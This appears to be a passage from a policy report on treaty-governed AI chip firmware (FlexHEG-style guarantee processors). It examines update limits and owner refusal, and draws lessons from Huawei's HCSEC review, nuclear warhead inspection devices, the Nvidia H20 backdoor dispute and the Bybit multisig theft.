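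Petrie and colleagues think fixing these limits in advance is probably infeasible, at least for early devices. To ban a "backdoor", a "kill switch" or "phoning home", the parties need a formal language to define those terms. It must be general enough for rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to reason about. Even a precisely defined ban may not prevent what the parties wanted to prevent. For example, if a treaty forbids chips to send messages to an authority, the authority could still renew licences only for owners who file a monthly report.

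The check would also have to sit in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update, so its programmers would have to get it right the first time. Petrie and Aarne note that a security flaw found later in that layer, or in a permanent baseline, could be patched only with the users' cooperation. An owner who benefited from the flaw would have little reason to cooperate.

Finally, the people with the power to set the rules might not agree to limit themselves. Owners and small states would gain the most from such limits but have the least influence over the design. A major state with a veto needs the limits less, because it can already block any update it dislikes. It might accept them if it expected to lose its veto.

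Davidad co-wrote the report that makes this case, so the difference is partly about timing. He proposes formal verification to address the fear of bugs, and recent AI-written proofs make a correct bottom layer more plausible than it was in 2025. But a proof would not help if the definition of "backdoor" were wrong, and it would not persuade a government to give up power.

Some of his requirements don't need a definition. If data can enter a building only through a one-way diode, no update can make the chips inside send anything out, whatever its code contains. The chips also can't use that connection to prove anything to a counterparty, so the treaty loses some of its verification.

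Numerical limits also avoid most definition problems. The parties could agree on a range for *F*, or a floor of 10²⁵ operations, without settling what counts as a backdoor. They could reduce the patching problem by letting a unanimous vote change the limit, though an owner without a vote would then have a weaker guarantee.

### Whether an owner can refuse

These limits restrict what the approvers can impose, but as long as policies expire, an owner still can't freely refuse an update that stays within the limits. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues promised that a device would never phone home without the owner's permission and review, but this gives the owner little protection if withholding permission shuts down their data centre.

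Making updates voluntary would restore owners' choice to accept or refuse them. But Aarne and Petrie point out that owners would install only the updates that benefited them, so restrictions could loosen but not tighten. Nobody could make owners fix security flaws, either. If the original firmware failed to count some operations, an owner could keep it for that reason.

Asking owners to prove which version they run, and punishing those who fall behind, would only partly help. If chips can return to older versions, a state could prove that it had installed the new policy and then secretly switch back. If they can't, a state could delay its update until its rivals had installed theirs, and break the new rules while only the rivals were bound by them.

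The 2024 report suggests a milder form of pressure, in which updated chips would not work with outdated ones or send them advanced models. The report leaves open whether this would be enough. This approach would put little pressure on a state that had enough outdated chips to train models without updated ones.

Another option is to use the devices only for verification. An owner could then decline to prove a claim, and other states would decide how to respond. Petrie and colleagues conclude that verification alone, without forced updates, is probably the best way to achieve the spirit of Davidad's original concept. But a state that left the agreement could immediately use all its chips for whatever the agreement had prohibited.

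Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would prefer to stay. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1 and the value of winning an AI race be *W*. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first state to defect wins a race that avoids one, staying is better when:

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, states stay as long as *q* is below 74%. If *W* is 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep *q* close to 50% under a verification agreement. But the model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most states would probably rather lose than face a catastrophe, which makes defection more tempting than in the model.

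Binding commitments are a compromise between verification and forced updates. An owner chooses a policy and locks its chips to it for a fixed period, during which nobody, including the owner, can remove or replace the policy. The owner can study the policy for as long as it likes before committing, and others can verify the commitment. States could reduce the risk of going first by taking turns to commit a few chips at a time. If they also promised to renew well before each term ended, the others would know from a missed renewal that a state might be about to leave.

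A small cloud company would gain less from these arrangements than a state would, because its government could still force it to accept an update or reveal information, even though the device no longer would.

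## Cases where parties had to accept code written by others

Governments and companies have had to rely on code or equipment from parties they did not trust, and some tried to check it first. No state has yet had to accept a pushed policy written by a rival.

### Huawei's source code in Britain

British telecoms companies have used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei since the 2000s. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire to reassure the government that this did not threaten national security. Huawei owned HCSEC, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its work, and its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. From 2014, a board of officials and industry representatives oversaw HCSEC, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

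The reviewers could read Huawei's source code, but they also had to establish that the software in British networks came from it. They first tried in 2011 and failed. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that a team at Huawei's head office had been sending only the parts of the source needed for features that British companies had bought, so the reviewers had been reading incomplete copies for years. Huawei had redelivered all the code by December 2017, and the Board noted in its 2018 report that every new package contained more code than before.

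Huawei could not reliably build the same product twice, so having the full source did not solve the problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) lists the causes. Build computers contained leftover code from earlier builds. Some compilers gave varying results, or optimised the code differently depending on the computer's settings. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. HCSEC described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

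| Year | Products evaluated | Matching source to shipped software |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | one product built repeatably |
| 2018 | 39 | checks on four pilot products unfinished |
| 2019 | 42 | eight builds matched |
| 2020 | 24 | eight builds met the standard |

The one success from 2017 was software for a piece of broadband equipment, and no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. HCSEC also accepted a file that was equivalent but not bit-for-bit identical, provided Huawei could easily explain the differences. Even after the eight matches in 2019, the board called the work "a bespoke project" for Britain, not a normal product of Huawei's build process, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei promised to support such matching for every official release of its network products sold in Britain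 from December 2020.

HCSEC had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. Few people had both the skills and the clearance. Huawei also made HCSEC's work harder by supplying different code to different customers. In 2019, HCSEC had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Treaty parties could avoid checking multiple versions by requiring every chip to run the same logged policy file.

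The reviewers found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. One of Huawei's fixes added a command that disabled other protections, which is a good reason to compare a patch with the version it replaces. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. This limits what treaty parties can learn from the case, because HCSEC was clearly good at finding careless mistakes, but nobody knows whether it would have found a deliberate backdoor.

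HCSEC normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019, it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a serious flaw so that Britain could protect itself first. A counterparty that found a loophole in a chip policy would also have to decide when to tell the author, and it might prefer to say nothing and use the loophole.

The United States, which was not part of the arrangement, then disrupted it by tightening its sanctions on Huawei in May 2020. According to the NCSC, the new rules could stop Huawei from sending designs and compiled files to HCSEC, because the centre belonged to a company on an American blacklist. Huawei moved HCSEC to a separate company that November, as the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes. The NCSC also expected Huawei to redesign its products with unfamiliar components or tools, and did not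 think HCSEC could hire enough people to check them. Chip policy reviewers could face the same problems if a country outside the treaty controlled the design software or the test equipment.

Britain eventually chose to remove the equipment from its most sensitive networks. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced orders to 35 operators that set an end-of-2027 deadline for removing Huawei from public 5G networks. The oversight board has since closed, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. In August 2026, the government proposed powers to ban suppliers in other critical sectors. It would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order, according to Martin (2026) in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. A treaty party cannot solve its problem this way, because even if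 it refuses to buy a rival's chips, it still needs to know what policy the rival is running on them.

A chip policy would be far smaller than Huawei's products, so matching its source to its compiled code should be easier. But Huawei, despite a strong commercial reason to cooperate, matched eight builds only about eight years after the first attempt. Treaty parties should therefore require a reproducible build before they sign the first policy, while they can still walk away.

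### Equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads

Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. An inspector can confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a full measurement would reveal secrets about the design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and displays only "pass" or "fail".

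The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the result reflects the measurement and that the host has no hidden switch. As Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, explained in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green whenever it likes.

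Britain and Norway worked on the problem together from 2007, in the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and the British playing the inspectors. A source of radioactive cobalt stood in for the weapon. The partners built one device that detected cobalt-60 and another that measured the ratio of two forms of plutonium. The second device used a simple 8-bit processor, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams.

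None of these efforts has produced a device that both sides of a real inspection would accept. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, attribute the difficulty to the electronics. An inspector may want to take the device apart after using it, but the host may not let it leave once it has measured a real warhead. AI chips present a similar conflict, because a chip that has been used in a company's data centre may hold parts of the company's models.

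For warhead inspections, Kütt and Glaser propose using a processor so old and simple that hiding anything in it would be very hard. They built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. The chip was also designed in the 1970s, before anyone had thought of using it for warhead inspections, so its designers had no reason to plant a backdoor for that purpose.

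The prototype first records a template from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It then measures another warhead and sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into twelve energy ranges, which takes two to three minutes. If *Tᵢ* is the template's count in range *i* and *Mᵢ* is the new count, it calculates:

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

A small total means the two objects emit similar radiation. Genuine warheads differ slightly in age and manufacture, so the parties negotiate the largest total that still counts as a pass.

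An old processor does not make the whole device trustworthy. The prototype needs two new circuit boards, one to power the detector and one to digitise its signals, and someone could tamper with those. Kütt and Glaser publish the designs and suggest replacing a ready-made power module with separate parts that people can inspect. A cheater could also put a modern chip inside an old 6502 case, so inspectors would have to examine samples. The template is secret, so the parties must store it somewhere they both trust.

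A guarantee processor could not be this simple, because it has to encrypt data and follow traffic among thousands of AI chips, and the Apple's processor runs at only about one million cycles per second. But a small part of the system might use vintage electronics. For example, an old processor could compare the outputs of two modern guarantee processors and let a job start only if both outputs are "allow".

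Treaty parties could also borrow the idea of using tools that predate the agreement. For Wheeler's compiler test, they could choose a second compiler released and archived before anyone proposed the treaty, because its developers could not have known what to attack.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with less computing power than its best chips so that it would comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, shortly after Nvidia said that the United States would let it resume sales, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company. It told Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip and to provide supporting documents.

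The regulator's public statement contained no technical evidence about the H20. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, as the Chip Security Act would require. It also cited American AI experts who had supposedly said that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. These points were about what Nvidia might be able or obliged to build, and did not show that it had built anything into the H20.

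Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that hackers would eventually find them. His main example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber also distinguished hidden controls from features that the owner can choose to use, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

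This was a reasonable argument about Nvidia's interests, but it did not prove anything about the H20. Chinese customers could test the chips they had, but they did not have the full design. Even a complete scan would have been hard to interpret, because the H20 belongs to a family of chips with 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502.

The suspicion became easier to understand on 13 August, when Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers containing AI chips, to find out whether smugglers were diverting them to China. The trackers were in the packaging or the servers, not in the chips, but a buyer who learned of them had good reason to worry about what else someone might do to a shipment in transit.

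Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025. The backdoor claim was probably not the only reason. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the regulator may have had a reason to leave that claim unresolved. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, which made the H20 less important.

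That same month, Nvidia announced optional software that would let data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their locations. Owners would install it themselves, and Nvidia planned to publish the source code of the part that runs on their machines. This addresses suspicion better than a denial would, because owners can read that code and decline to use the software. Foster's later account of his private talks with Nvidia suggests that the company could build chip tracking, but it isn't evidence that the H20 had any.

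FlexHEG chips would openly contain the kind of control that China accused Nvidia of hiding, so a similar dispute would be about who could use that control and whether the chip had a second, undisclosed one. Both sides could examine the published design. In the H20 dispute, the regulator risked little by accusing Nvidia, and Nvidia had no accepted way to disprove the accusation. A treaty could also require an accuser to identify a particular behaviour or circuit, which a joint team would then test.

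### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft, then the largest of its kind, to North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program carried out a transaction only if enough authorised people had signed it, much as a guarantee processor would install a policy only after *k* approvers signed it.

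The signers used a website run by Safe, the company behind the wallet software. They also had hardware devices that kept their private keys away from their computers. The attack went as follows:

1. The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe and used that access to change the website's code on 19 February.
2. The new code did nothing unusual for most customers. It waited for a transaction from Bybit's wallet.
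3. Two days later, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer. The website displayed that transfer but sent different data to their signing devices.
4. The devices showed technical data that did not make the real effect clear, and the signers approved it.
5. The wallet checked the signatures, found them valid and carried out the transaction.

The transaction that the signers approved replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the thieves, who then emptied the wallet. The thieves restored the website's original code within about two minutes of the theft, but investigators found the altered version in files that the signers' browsers had saved.

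Bybit's signers had access to everything they needed to check the transaction. The wallet's program was public, and the data on their devices described the transaction accurately, though it had to be decoded. All of the signers relied on the website to decode it. Requiring more signatures would not have helped if the additional signers had relied on the same website.

This is the closest of the four cases to a pushed policy, because Petrie and Aarne's approvers would also sign a hash that no person can read. An intruder could deceive them without stealing their keys, by changing the software that shows them what they are about to sign. The intruder could also target the attack in the same way, with a program that displays every policy correctly until it receives one that affects a particular data centre.

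The theft drew attention to work on readable signing. In 2024, Ledger, which makes signing devices, had already proposed a standard called ERC-7730. Under this standard, the device uses a separate file to display a transaction in words, such as "send 100 ether to this address", instead of as a string of numbers. In June 2025, the Ethereum Foundation listed blind signing, where people approve data they can't understand, among the main security problems for users.

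If the sender of a chip policy also wrote the file that explained it, the device would display the sender's own summary, which would look more official but be no more reliable than the sender. The approvers would have to review the description files or write their own. These files also work best for familiar actions, such as a change in the limit *b*. A completely new program needs the kind of analysis discussed in earlier sections.

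Other tools simulate a transaction and show what would change. A simulation of the Bybit transaction could have revealed that it replaced the wallet's program, even if it could not show what the new one did. Signers can also calculate the transaction's hash on a separate computer and compare it with the hash on the signing device. The approver of a chip policy could similarly rebuild the policy file, run the old and new versions on its own list of jobs, and then check the hash on the signing device.

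A limit fixed in advance might have stopped the theft even if no one had noticed the false display. Newer versions of Safe's wallet let owners add a check that rejects certain transactions even when the signatures are valid. A check that forbade replacing the wallet's program would have blocked this one. Similarly, a chip that accepted only new values for *a* and *b* would reject a new program, whatever the approvers thought they had signed.

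### Joint design, justified choices and paired processors

Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways for rival states to build a guarantee processor and enclosure that they could all trust. The states could adapt an existing commercial design, create a new one together, or combine parts from different blocs. Adapting an existing design would be quicker, but companies usually make their designs to resist less determined attackers and under pressure to release products fast.

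Aarne and Petrie think the states could probably check software and processor designs that already exist. Physical enclosures are harder because there is no established way to prove that an enclosure resists tampering, so Aarne and Petrie expect that the states will need to design a new one together. The Huawei case is a reason for caution about checking existing software. HCSEC's experts had years to work on existing code and still spent much of their effort on a build process that nobody had designed for outside review.

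Joint design would have let Huawei's reviewers demand a reproducible build at the start and given China a real design to examine in the H20 dispute. But the nuclear case shows that working together is not enough. Britain and Norway were allies and published their work, but they still did not produce a device ready for real inspections. An earlier system that Russia and the United States worked on with the International Atomic Energy Agency did not lead to an accepted device either.

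During a joint design, Aarne and Petrie would have the participants justify each choice, so that a backdoor would stand out as a choice with no good reason. They mention two American encryption standards that people suspected of containing deliberate weaknesses:

- **DES**, from the 1970s, contained tables of numbers that its designers did not fully explain. Around 1990, outside researchers discovered a new kind of attack and found that the tables made DES unusually resistant to it.
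- **Dual_EC_DRBG**, a method of generating random numbers from the 2000s, also contained unexplained numbers. In 2007, two researchers showed that whoever chose them could have kept a secret that made the output predictable.

Outsiders could not tell the helpful numbers from the dangerous ones by looking at them. If the designers had been required to explain how they chose the numbers, people could have worried less about the tables in DES and rejected the other design earlier. But a dishonest designer can invent a good reason, as the xz attacker did by presenting hidden code as test files. Reviewers can use an explanation to decide where to look, but they still need to check that it is true.

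The third proposal is to pass everything through two guarantee processors that follow the same specification, each designed and made by a different bloc. The device would lock down if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one bloc's processor would not be enough to get a forbidden job approved. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they think would be tolerable.

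The two processors would need a trusted component to compare their outputs, and an enclosure to protect that component. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, each built by a different bloc. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since the builder would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. They reject this arrangement for guarantee processors because a bloc could use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

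The Bybit case best supports pairing. If half the signers had used a separate program from another supplier, on different computers, they would have seen a different transaction from the one shown on the altered website. The nuclear case also supports pairing, but for a different reason: neither host nor inspector will rely on a device that only the other controls.

However, pairing would not have settled China's complaint about a kill switch, because if a chip locks down whenever its two processors disagree, either bloc can shut it down by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Pairing protects confidentiality and integrity but reduces availability. Petrie and Aarne's version with three processors and a majority vote would avoid this, but the rivals would have to agree on who makes the third. Baker and colleagues describe another option, in which devices that both sides have vetted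 sit outside the AI chips and check the data passing between the chips. A state could then verify how a rival used its chips without trusting the company that made them.

Someone also has to check the finished hardware. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand and assigning the rest to customers at random. If a cheater compromises *n* devices, the chance that at least one enters the sample is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 devices and over 99% for 5,000. The tests must then recognise the compromised device. But if the cheater needs only one device to smuggle out a model, the chance that it enters the sample is 0.1%. New devices have not yet handled anybody's secrets, so sampling them avoids the problem that arose with the warhead equipment.

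Neither pairing nor sampling would stop a bad policy, because two uncompromised processors from rival blocs would both install P₃ and block the targeted job. To guard against that, the approvers would have to pair their reviews of the policy too. Each bloc could build its own tools to rebuild and analyse a policy, and nobody would sign until the approvers had explained any difference between the results.
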